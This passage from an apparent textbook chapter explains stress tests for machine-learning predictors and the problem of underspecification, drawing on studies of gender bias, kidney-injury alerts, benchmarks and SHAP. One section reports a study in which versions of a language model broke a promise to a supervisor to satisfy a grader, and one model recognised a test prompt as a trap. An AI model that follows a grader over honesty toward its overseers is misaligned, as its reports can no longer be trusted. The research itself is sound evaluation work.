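The matched sets came from templates by Webster and colleagues, in which the subject of a sentence is a profession, "a man" or "a woman". For each profession they calculated a *similarity delta*. If D is the sentence "a doctor is walking", and W and M are the same sentence with "a woman" and "a man" as its subject, then

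δ(doctor) = sim(W, D) − sim(M, D).

A model with no gender association for doctors should have a delta of about zero. A negative delta means the model treats the doctor as more like the man. D'Amour and colleagues then correlated each model's deltas with the percentage of women in each profession, as measured by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. Accuracy on the similarity task hardly predicted them (rank correlation 0.21, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.40). A developer could therefore choose a model with a much weaker correlation with the employment figures while losing little or no accuracy.

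A correlation measures how closely the deltas track employment, not how large they are. A model with deltas of a hundredth of a point could reach 0.7 without any visible effect on its output, while a model that puts every profession closer to "man" by the same large amount would show no correlation. An auditor should also report the average delta and the slope of the line through the deltas. D'Amour and colleagues use the slope as a proxy for reliance on gender when they compare two models, but they report correlations for all 100.

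They repeated the study on pronoun resolution, in which a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentions a person by profession and one other possible referent, and its wording makes clear which of them the pronoun means. The edit changes the pronoun's gender, and the delta is how much this changes the probability the model assigns to the profession. Every copy had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the deltas and employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Rudinger and colleagues had earlier found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of system, so the correlation varied about as much when only the seed changed as when the whole design did.

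The pretraining seed affected the gender correlation on both tasks. The F ratio was 9.7 for sentence similarity and 7.9 for pronouns, well above the chance threshold of about 2.5. For pronouns in particular, models from the same pretraining run clustered together.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the main pattern in how the scores of the 20 similarity models fine-tuned from one pretrained network departed from the group average. Models at one extreme of this pattern treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", almost as contradictions, while models at the other extreme did not. This is good evidence that the models differ in a meaningful way, but the pattern accounts for only 22% of the variation and matches stereotypes mainly at its extremes.

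### Kidney-injury alerts

The hospital study used records from 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. Every six hours, the model estimates a patient's risk of developing acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within the next 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues compared 15 versions of the model with different seeds and recurrent units.

The researchers suspected that the model used the hospital's routine as a shortcut. Kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day, but staff take most creatinine samples between midnight and noon, as part of routine blood tests. A later sample is more likely to mean that a doctor is worried. Among patients with a creatinine sample, the rate of kidney injury was 5% to 6% in the first half of the day and about 9% in the second. The other tests ordered with the sample provide a similar clue, since doctors often order a smaller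 panel when monitoring someone closely. A predictor that relies on these habits could fail at a hospital with different ones.

D'Amour and colleagues made two edits to the test records. The first shifted a patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours, which changed the time of day of every entry but kept their order and spacing. The second made the same shift and also deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury, leaving a basic panel of seven.

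If we average over the edited records, this is a shifted evaluation. The metric was the normalised area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards a model for catching true cases without raising many false alerts. The two edits together lowered scores by between 1.0 and 2.5 points, depending on the model and the time of day. They also drove the models apart. Within each six-hour period, the best and worst of the 15 were 1.1 to 1.2 points apart on the original records, 1.4 to 1.6 after the time shift, and 1.6 to 2.0 after both edits. (The paper's text gives an overall range of 34.59 to 36.61 on the original records. That is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by time of day, and would mean that the edits narrowed the gap.)

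Much of that gap is between models with different types of recurrent unit. The five models that use LSTM units scored within 0.3 points of one another in every six-hour period before the edits and within about 0.5 points afterwards. Based on these averages, a hospital would have little reason to prefer one of the five over the others.

The same records give a contrastive evaluation if we compare each decision before and after the edit. D'Amour and colleagues did this for two LSTMs that differed only in their seed, counting the patient-timepoints at which the risk score crossed the model's alert threshold. Their published counts for the two edits combined add up to these totals:

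| Change in decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Flips shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert disappears | 15,676 | 16,303 | 6,112 |
| Alert appears | 4,244 | 4,631 | 770 |

The study moved records to each of the four periods of the day, so one timepoint can appear up to four times. The edits flipped almost the same number of decisions in the two models, 19,920 and 20,934, but only about a third of the flips were shared. The models would look alike if compared only by flip rate, and it takes a case-by-case comparison to show that the edits changed decisions about mostly different patients and times.

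The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce. The paper reports about 810,000 timepoints with a creatinine sample. If these totals cover all those timepoints, each edited four ways, the flip rate is about 0.6%. Two models that flipped independently would then share about 130 flips instead of 6,882. Some of the same cases are evidently borderline for both models. Two models can also lose the same alert only if both raised it before the edit, so part of the mismatch may reflect earlier disagreement. The score differences are more direct evidence that the models rely unequally on the hospital's routine. D'Amour and colleagues plotted them for two of the LSTMs and found one far more sensitive to the edits than the other.

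For records from between midnight and 6 a.m., most of the flips seem to come from removing the extra blood tests. Removing only those tests flipped 1,668 of Model 1's decisions, and changing the time of day as well raised the total to between 1,794 and 2,096.

In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the timestamp from the data and retrained an LSTM. In this single run, it scored 36.8 on the original task, slightly above the other models, so the pipeline did not need the timestamp to achieve its held-out score. But the network had recovered the time of day from other features. An extra output, trained to read the time from the network's internal state without influencing the network's own training, was 85% accurate, whereas guessing among four equally likely periods would be 25% accurate. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model with no access to the hospital's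 routine would score as well.

### When the edit is at fault

A flip can also result from a badly designed edit. Most obviously, an edit can change the correct answer when the contract assumes that it does not. If 5% of the edits do this, a perfect predictor will have a flip rate of 5%. In the kidney study, the deleted blood tests are informative about a patient's health, and kidney function varies over the day. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat their edits as approximations. A careful doctor might also revise an estimate after losing those results, so the right flip rate is not zero, and its exact value is unknown. Comparing the models with each other is safer because both were tested on the same edited records.

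An edit can also produce an input that would never occur, such as an evening record with a pattern of tests that staff order only at dawn. The predictor may then respond to the strange combination rather than to the time of day. This is hard to avoid, because separating two features that always occur together creates an input unlike the training data. In D1, changing bit 2, 3 or 5 alone always gives a string that the source never produces. Retraining can partly check for this problem. If a retrained predictor with equal accuracy handles the same edited inputs correctly, their strangeness does not make failure inevitable.

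Editing too little causes the opposite error. If a tester had changed only the timestamp in the kidney records, a model that could infer the time from the rest of the record might have hardly responded, and so passed the test while still relying on the hospital's routine. Moving the whole record was therefore the better edit. Similarly, changing "Mary" to "John" in a letter of reference removes little information about gender if the letter later mentions "her" research. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, also alters inputs and has the same difficulty with correlated features.

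Contrastive tests cover only the edits that someone thought to make. CheckList is designed to help testers think of more by giving them a grid to fill in, with linguistic abilities such as handling negation on one axis and kinds of test on the other. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The grid still contains only the abilities that someone listed, and a model's success on one test may not help much in predicting its success on another. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned for natural language inference, rank correlations between HANS and the other stress tests ranged only from about −0.1 to 0.2.

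### Editing the questions put to language models

Matched sets are slow to write by hand, but language models can now write much of them. *FLUKE* (2025) takes existing test cases and makes a minimal change to a linguistic feature of the text while keeping the task the same. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the changes and people checked them, which guards against edits that accidentally alter the correct answer.

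Which changes mattered depended heavily on the task. Large language models were more robust overall than older pretrained models but still brittle, and on some tasks models trained to reason step by step did worse than ordinary ones. Larger models were more robust mainly to superficial changes. Models also tended to handle valid changes to the language worse than deliberate corruption of the text, so a test made only of spelling mistakes and scrambled characters could overstate their robustness. A model's ability to write text with a given feature did not predict how well it handled that feature in a question. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

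*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tested 18 much newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has an original and three variants that keep the underlying logic but change the wording, the objects or the layout. A new layout can change the correct answer, so the benchmark scores whether each answer is right, not whether it stays the same. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in total. This is a stricter form of the consistency that Gardner and colleagues measured.

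The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%. Given its single-attempt accuracy of 97.8%, Astra would have passed only about 70% of families if its errors had fallen at random. Its errors must therefore cluster, and nearly all of them fall in the 7.6% of families it failed, where it was wrong roughly 29% of the time. The models' main weakness is visual perception, to which Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image.

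In the family score, both the version of the question and the attempt vary, so a model can fail because an edit causes an error or because it sometimes gets even the original question wrong. Kelly and colleagues also use a score that requires four correct attempts at a single question, which reflects only the second cause. Comparing the two scores helps a tester isolate the effect of the edits.

The scores also understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models. The benchmark compares different products, not retrained copies of one, so it cannot show whether another seed would have produced a more consistent model.

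*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) extends the contrastive idea to a model's beliefs, which a tester cannot edit in the input. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act identically, just as Rules 2 and 5 agree on all of D1.

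Separating them requires a situation in which the grader and the developers want different things. Simply describing one in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model took the stated preference of the grader for a trap and did the opposite. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents the grader prefers some behaviour f and the developers prefer its opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks. If R₁ is the rate of f in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the measure is

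Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A positive Δ means behaviour follows the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when a rate is close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. The starting model, the tasks and the amount and style of the documents stay fixed, and only the assignment of preferences varies. Unlike an ordinary contrastive evaluation, which runs one predictor on two inputs, this compares two edited predictors on the same input.

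One test of honesty used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. To finish the task, a model had to break a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the later version was much more sensitive to what its documents said the grader rewarded.

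Højmark and colleagues first gave models documents about one authority's preferences at a time, but this edit changed too much. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given a document in which European law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted the style, so its behaviour shifted whichever authority the documents described. They solved this by putting two authorities in direct conflict. When they tested the method on three models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, the gaps on short Python tasks identified the right authority each time.

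As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version of o3 well below its original rate, probably because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent. A fair comparison is therefore between the two edited copies, not with the original model.

In separate coding tests, Højmark and colleagues measured neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and again found that o3 more often chose the style the grader favored as training went on. They did one fine-tuning run for each direction of each choice and collected about 300 answers per test. The reported intervals cover chance variation among those answers but not variation between fine-tuning seeds. The three style choices gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds would be a better check.

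## What each test can detect, and how to choose among them

The D1 strings are simple enough to show what each kind of stress test can detect. Suppose again that Rule 2 is correct, and add a fourth candidate, the *Majority Rule*, which labels a string POS if at least two of bits 2, 3 and 5 are 1. All four rules fit D1 perfectly. The shifted test below uses three of the four strings that Hinns and colleagues added in D2: 01001 (POS), 11100 (POS) and 00001 (NEG). The contrastive tests flip one irrelevant bit in each of the eight D1 strings. This flip should never change the label.

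| Test | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 5 | Majority Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified: accuracy in any subgroup of D1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted: correct labels on the new strings | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Contrastive: labels that change with bit 3 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Contrastive: labels that change with bit 5 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 8/8 | 0/8 |

Rule 2 and the Majority Rule have identical results but disagree on a quarter of all five-bit strings, including 10111, the remaining string in D2. Its correct label is NEG because bit 2 is 0, but the Majority Rule gives POS because bits 3 and 5 are both 1. Flipping bit 2 in the D1 strings should change every label. It changes all eight of Rule 2's labels and none of the Majority Rule's, so this edit distinguishes the two rules.

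### Where the blind spots come from

Because a predictor's score on a stratum depends only on its outputs for the cases in that stratum, predictors that agree on every test case get the same stratified scores, however the tester defines the strata. In practice, predictors with equal held-out accuracy usually disagree on some cases, so a stratified evaluation can often distinguish them. High accuracy limits how much their scores can differ, though. If a predictor's overall error rate is e, its error rate in a stratum that makes up a share w of the test set cannot exceed e/w. Two predictors that are both 99% accurate can therefore differ by at most 10 points on a tenth of the test set, and by at most 2 points on half of it.

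A shifted evaluation can separate predictors that agree on all the original data, but only if the new data include cases on which they differ. In each of the 24 strings outside D1, one of bits 2, 3 and 5 differs from the other two. The Majority Rule is wrong only on the eight strings where bit 2 is the one that differs, and the shifted test in the table includes none of them. A tester who drew three of the 24 strings at random would miss all eight about 28% of the time. The choice of strings also affects the ranking. Rule 3 beats Rule 5 in the table only because bit 5 is the one that differs in two of the three strings and bit 3 in one. On all 24 strings, Rule 3 and Rule 5 each get eight right.

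The contrastive tests miss the Majority Rule because they flip one bit at a time. Flipping bits 3 and 5 together would change all eight of the rule's labels. One-feature edits can therefore miss a predictor that relies on several redundant features, such as the many words in a letter that reveal a person's gender.

In this example, a shifted evaluation on the edited strings would give the same information as the contrastive evaluation, because every rule labels the original strings correctly, so every flip is a new error. The contrastive evaluation adds information only when predictors also make mistakes on the original inputs.

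### When invariance leaves a trace in subgroups

A contrastive requirement can also have consequences for subgroups, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, such as the genre of a film when a model predicts a star rating from the text of a review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the genre had been z and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z requires the predictor f to give the same output for every version of the text:

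f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. A contrastive test checks this for the few edits that a tester can make. Nobody can check it in full, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask what pattern an invariant predictor must produce in ordinary data, and find that the answer depends on what causes what.

A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text, so here the label Y causes the features. In this case invariance implies

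f(X) ⟂ Z | Y,

which means that among reviews with the same true rating, the predictions have the same distribution in every genre. In other tasks the features cause the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it is helpful. Suppose a model predicts those votes and should ignore whether the review is positive or negative. If sentiment and helpfulness are associated only because of a common cause, such as the type of product, invariance implies

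f(X) ⟂ Z,

which means that positive and negative reviews must receive the same distribution of predictions overall. If the association instead comes from the way someone selected the data, and sentiment adds nothing useful, the condition within each label applies again. Fairness researchers call the condition within labels *equalised odds* and the overall condition *demographic parity*.

Choosing the wrong condition can produce a false alarm. Suppose 70% of horror reviews and 30% of romance reviews are favourable, and a predictor that ignores genre correctly identifies 95% of favourable reviews and 80% of unfavourable ones in both genres. It satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it labels 72.5% of horror reviews favourable and 42.5% of romance reviews. Its accuracy also differs, at 90.5% for horror and 84.5% for romance. An auditor who compared accuracy across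 genres might wrongly conclude that the predictor uses genre.

The opposite inference is also unsafe, because a predictor can satisfy the right condition without being invariant. The condition constrains only the distribution of predictions, so individual predictions can still change. If changing the genre raised half the predictions and lowered the other half by a matching amount, the distribution could stay the same while every prediction changed. An unrecorded common cause of Z and the features may also hide the effect, or the data may lack some values of Z. D1 is an extreme example of missing values. No two of its strings have the same label and different values of bit 5, so there is nothing to compare within labels and Rule 5 satisfies the condition automatically.

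Veitch and colleagues also work out when invariance helps under a shift. They consider distributions that share a causal structure and a mix of labels, and differ only in the common cause or in how the data were selected. For example, horror fans might write most of the reviews on one website and romance fans on another. If the label causes the features, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest loss among invariant predictors on the new distribution. If the features cause the label, this result requires further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious.

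Even then, a predictor that uses Z might do better. Genre can influence parts of the text that are informative about the rating on every website, and an invariant predictor has to ignore them. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor is therefore not always the best choice for the worst possible shift. They prove that, under the conditions above, it is the best choice if the association is purely spurious, those parts of the text add nothing, and each value of Z occurs with more than one label. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, D1 violates the last one for bit 5, but Rule 2, which ignores bit 5, is right on every string.

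They tested these ideas by fine-tuning BERT with a penalty on differences between the distributions of its predictions. In one experiment, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry an artificial signal, trained models to predict the rating, and then reversed the signal in the test reviews. The reversal flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions with the penalty that matched the causal structure, and as few as 2.8% with the mismatched penalty. In another experiment, where the label again caused the text, the mismatched penalty made models more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

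The matching penalty also improved accuracy on reviews where the association between sentiment and label differed from the training data, but lowered it on reviews like those in the training data. One would expect this if the association helped on the original distribution, which makes the fault at least partly structural.

### Good results on one test rarely carry over to another

A predictor that is robust on one stress test may not be robust on others, so running only one or two tests may not be enough. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* provides evidence of this from 100 fine-tuned BERT models. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 12 language-inference stress tests. Two versions of the same test, differing only in whether their sentences came from the same genres as the training data, could be closely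 correlated. The correlation was 0.8 between the two spelling tests and also between the two antonym tests. Correlations between tests of different weaknesses were mostly between −0.2 and 0.3. The highest of these, at 0.4 to 0.5, were between negation and word overlap.

If scores are roughly normal and a developer picks the best of 100 models on one test, that model will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that test. Its expected advantage on a second test is only 0.25 standard deviations if the correlation between the tests is 0.1, compared with two if the correlation is 0.8. Sampling noise in the scores probably makes the measured correlations somewhat too low. The 100 models also come from only five pretrained networks, so the estimates are less precise than they would be if each model had been pretrained separately.

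Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for a more stable pattern in larger language models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a small sample from one language-inference dataset and repeatedly measured its accuracy on that dataset and seven others. For each of the other datasets d, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy at step t from accuracy on the original dataset, and calculated the residual

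e_t(d) = actual accuracy on d − accuracy predicted from the original dataset.

They then correlated the residuals for each pair of datasets, which removes the improvement that all the scores share as training proceeds. No general pattern remained. The same pair of datasets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, and larger models did not have stronger correlations. One OPT model fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

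These correlations compare stages of a training run, and neighbouring stages are not independent, so they do not directly measure variation between retrained copies. They are still some evidence that the BERT results are not peculiar to one old model. A developer with several requirements should test each one, preferably with more than one test.

### The smallest test that separates two candidates

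If a developer already has several candidate predictors, the disagreements between them can guide the choice of test. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, define the *separation cost* of two candidates P and P′ as the cost of the cheapest permitted edit q on which their answers differ:

k(P, P′) = min { cost(q) : P(q) ≠ P′(q) }.

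Their procedure finds a permitted edit, within a cost limit R, on which at least two remaining candidates disagree. It then obtains the true answer for that edit and discards every candidate that gave a different one. It repeats this until no such edit remains. If the truth was among the original candidates, every survivor must agree with it on all permitted edits within the limit, including untested ones.

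In D1, suppose each flipped bit counts as one unit of change and the developer starts from 01101. Flipping bit 2 gives 00101, which Rule 2 labels NEG and the other three rules label POS. If an expert confirms that NEG is correct, only Rule 2 fits, so one label is enough. If the Majority Rule were correct, the developer would need three labels, because each new string separates just one of the four rules from the rest.

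Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that ordinary data cannot replace such edits. Any learner that sees only ordinary data will, for some truth consistent with that data, have an expected error on the edits of at least half the largest disagreement between candidates compatible with the data. Collecting more data of the same kind does not lower this minimum if the critical cases never occur.

One demonstration of the problem uses pictures that each contain three handwritten digits. The first digit indicates one of the other two, and the label depends on whether the indicated digit is at least 5. In the training pictures, high-valued digits are close to red and low-valued ones close to green. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 of these pictures learned to use the colour. They made no errors on held-out pictures, but after edits to a single digit they disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of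 the time.

The researchers then used the procedure to find out what 18 specially built networks respond to. The candidates were descriptions of the network, and the network's own output supplied the true answer. Certifying a network's behaviour around one picture took an average of 13.6 edits. For 96% of the pictures, the candidates included a correct description, and the certificate was right in all 1,728 runs on those pictures.

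The guarantee fails if the correct rule is not among the candidates. Suppose retraining had produced Rules 3 and 5 and the Majority Rule, but not Rule 2. All three label 00101 POS, so the procedure would never check that string. It would check 01001 and 01100, eliminate Rules 3 and 5, and certify the Majority Rule, which is wrong on a quarter of all strings. This happened in practice with three networks whose design matched none of the candidate descriptions. When the permitted edits included changes to an internal value of the network, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit ended with an invalid certificate.

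Checking random edits as well, including ones on which the candidates agree, helps to catch invalid certificates. Twenty such checks exposed 69% of them. If the surviving candidates are wrong on a share ρ of permitted edits, finding an error with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks. For the Majority Rule, with ρ = 0.25, twelve random strings would give a 95% chance of finding one.

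Finding the smallest separating edit can take exponential time in the worst case, and the networks in the experiment were unusually easy to inspect because each digit passed through a single internal unit. Even without the certificate, a developer can use the idea by running several retrained predictors on a large pool of unlabelled or edited inputs and spending the labelling budget on those where the predictors disagree. This finds differences between predictors efficiently, but the developer still needs other tests to find faults they all share.

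### Choosing a test

The contract usually determines which of the three questions in this table a developer needs to answer, and therefore which kind of test to use.

| | Stratified | Shifted | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does performance differ between groups? | Does average performance survive this change? | Does the output respond correctly to this edit? |
| Data needed | Enough test cases in each group | Cases from the new distribution | Ordinary cases and a valid edit |
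| Labels needed | Correct answers and group membership | Correct answers; transformed cases can often keep their old ones | None, if the right response to the edit is known |
| Main cost | Finding cases from small groups | Collecting and labelling new cases | Designing and checking edits |
| Typical false alarm | One group has harder cases or worse labels | The new cases are too degraded for anyone to classify | The edit changes the right answer or creates an impossible input |
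| Typical miss | A fault in a group that nobody recorded | A change that the new data do not contain | A shortcut that nobody thought to edit |

Testers often lack the data for the ideal test. A hospital about to buy a new X-ray machine, for example, may have no labelled images from it. Testers commonly make simple changes to the brightness, contrast or sharpness of existing images instead, but a mild change may have no effect and a strong one may produce an unrealistic image.

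*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic substitute. The researchers trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if a different scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. The model needed images from the new scanner but no diagnoses for them. The researchers compared the change in classifier performance on the generated images with the change on real images from that scanner. For pneumonia classifiers, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93, against 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations.

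That result is less impressive for choosing between similar predictors. The 18 classifiers form two groups of nine, one for each direction of the scanner change. According to the paper, performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and the generated images correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall every time. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A test that distinguished the two groups perfectly but ranked classifiers within each group at random would have an expected τ of about 0.53. The reported value was 0.49. The generated images therefore predicted the effect of a scanner change well, but there is little sign that they identified which classifiers would be most robust to it. The evidence is better for a change in patients' recorded sex, where τ was 0.70.

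A developer with enough resources should run all three kinds of test. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) presents software that puts results for subgroups, transformed inputs, deliberate attacks and separate test sets into a single report. In one example, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 90.9% on the ordinary SNLI test to 65.8% when the software added typing errors. The report also showed that the errors made the model predict "contradiction" more often.

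The lowest score among the nine subgroups in the same report was 79.5%, but that subgroup had only 39 cases. Its 95% Wilson interval, 64% to 89%, barely excludes the overall accuracy, and the lowest of nine scores is likely to be low partly by chance. The evidence for a problem with typing errors is much stronger, because that test used more than 9,000 cases. A report that presents both results should include the sample sizes, as this one does.

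### What to do after a failure

Before changing anything, a developer should rule out the false alarms in the table and run the failed test on several retrained predictors. If some pass, the developer can use one of them or add a requirement that makes the pipeline produce passing predictors more reliably. If they all fail, the pipeline probably needs different data or a different objective.

People often combine equally accurate predictors by averaging or voting. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this may not beat carefully choosing one predictor, because some of the combined predictors may generalise badly. For example, a vote between Rules 2, 3 and 5 is the same as the Majority Rule. It makes 8 errors on the 24 strings outside D1, compared with 16 each for Rules 3 and 5 and none for Rule 2.

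A constraint builds the missing requirement into training. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, researchers predicted whether 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer would survive for ten years. Some ordinary models predicted better survival odds when the cancer was at a more advanced stage and everything else was unchanged, which doctors do not expect. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should only raise or only lower the predicted odds, then trained a model constrained to follow their answers, with no loss of performance.

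D'Amour and colleagues expect held-out accuracy to stay largely unchanged after a constraint is added whenever underspecification is the main problem, because some of the equally accurate predictors already satisfy the constraint. A clear loss of accuracy suggests a structural conflict, provided that the constraint is sensible and the optimiser can still fit the data well. The developer must then decide whether the better behaviour is worth the lower accuracy.

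More data can also help if it breaks the association that the predictor exploited. In the coloured-digit experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues gave one digit in ten a random colour. With enough training pictures of this kind, the error on single-digit edits fell from 26% to 3%.

After changing the pipeline, a developer should retrain it several times before concluding that the change worked. Sanchez and colleagues calculate that, given the variation between seeds they consider typical, a larger test set is not enough to support a claimed improvement of about one percentage point. More test cases reduce the uncertainty about one trained predictor's performance but do not show how well the next one will perform.

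### Why selection uses up a test

Once a developer has used a stress test to choose a predictor, the test no longer gives a fair estimate of how good that predictor is. Suppose 50 retrained predictors all have a true accuracy of 80% on some shifted distribution, and the test has 287 cases. Jordan's approximation gives noise of about 1.9 points for a test of this size, so the best of the 50 will typically score about 84%. On new cases from the same distribution, it will score about 80%. If the predictors do differ in true accuracy, choosing the highest scorer still makes sense, but its score will usually be too high.

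*Winning by Peeking* (2026) found this problem in comparisons of software that builds models automatically. One program tried roughly 40 candidates in a minute and reported the best score on the test set. Of its wins over competitors, 63% were smaller than the median boost that the paper attributes to selection alone.

The simplest remedy is to hold some cases back. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses this approach to study language model leaderboards, ranking the models on one half of the tasks and scoring the chosen ones on the other. A developer can split a stress test the same way, though the results from each half will be noisier. In a contrastive test, an original and its edited copies should stay in the same half, or the reserved cases will not really be new.

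Reusing a test makes the problem worse, especially when each result influences the next attempt. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if someone chooses k models without looking at the n test cases, the largest gap between true and measured performance is on the order of √(log k / n). If earlier results guide the choice of later models, the gap can reach the order of √(k/n). For 50 models and 1,000 cases, these gaps are about 6 and 22 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

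The paper also explains that the damage is often much smaller in practice because models tend to make many of the same mistakes. Testing another model therefore reveals less about the test set than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated. This protection may be weaker for stress tests, because models that agree on ordinary data can disagree widely on shifted data, as the ResNet-50 copies did on ObjectNet.

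If new data are scarce, a developer can limit how much each test result reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares a result on an open dataset with the result on a reserved one. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise it returns a value with noise added. This allows a very large number of queries, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. The guarantee assumes all cases come from the same distribution, so a developer would need an open and a reserved sample of the same stress test.

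Fresh cases of the same kind do not solve every problem with model selection. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures in which answers that are common in the training data are rare in the test data, and vice versa. The benchmark had no separate set for choosing models, so most researchers used the test set. A program that ignored the pictures and guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training, scored 83% on yes/no questions, above every published method in the comparison. On questions distributed like the training data, it scored 55%.

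The random guesser would do just as well on new questions from the same test distribution, because it exploits how the benchmark was built rather than chance features of particular questions. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* therefore recommends also testing the same trained model on ordinary held-out data, and building future benchmarks with several types and degrees of shift. A developer who has used one stress test to select a predictor needs new cases to correct the score. The developer also needs a differently constructed test of the same requirement to check whether the predictor has learned more than how to pass the original.

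## Why tests of outputs do not measure explanations

All three kinds of stress test score a predictor's outputs. Hinns and colleagues argue that this leaves some underspecification undetected, because two predictors can give the same output for different reasons. They write that existing methods, with a few exceptions, work "solely with traditional prediction metrics" such as accuracy, and they propose comparing the predictors' explanations instead. Hinns (2022), in *Quantifying Underspecification in Machine Learning with Explainable AI*, adds that the problem is particularly likely with two-label classification. For example, Rules 2 and 3 both label 01101 POS, and the label doesn't show that one rule used bit 2 and the other used bit 3.

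Outputs can still be evidence of how a model produced them. For example, a model that relies on shared words gets many of the HANS sentences wrong. But somebody had to suspect that shortcut before writing the sentences, and Hinns and colleagues want a method that doesn't require suspecting a particular shortcut first.

A predictor's *explanation behaviour* is the set of explanations it yields under a stated explanation method, as distinct from its outputs. The method must be stated because two methods can explain the same prediction differently. Hinns and colleagues use SHAP, a *feature attribution* method that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction.

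### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among the people who earned it. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Bo would earn 20 alone, and they would earn 50 together. If Ann starts and Bo joins her, Ann adds 10 and Bo adds 40. If Bo starts, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. The *Shapley value* is the average amount a person adds over all possible orders, so Ann gets 20 and Bo gets 30.

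For M players, let v(S) be the payout that a group S would earn. Player i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the formula to a prediction f(x). The players are the features of x, and v(S) is the predictor's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the average output over some background data when no features are known, and f(x) when all of them are. The SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between f(x) and that average.

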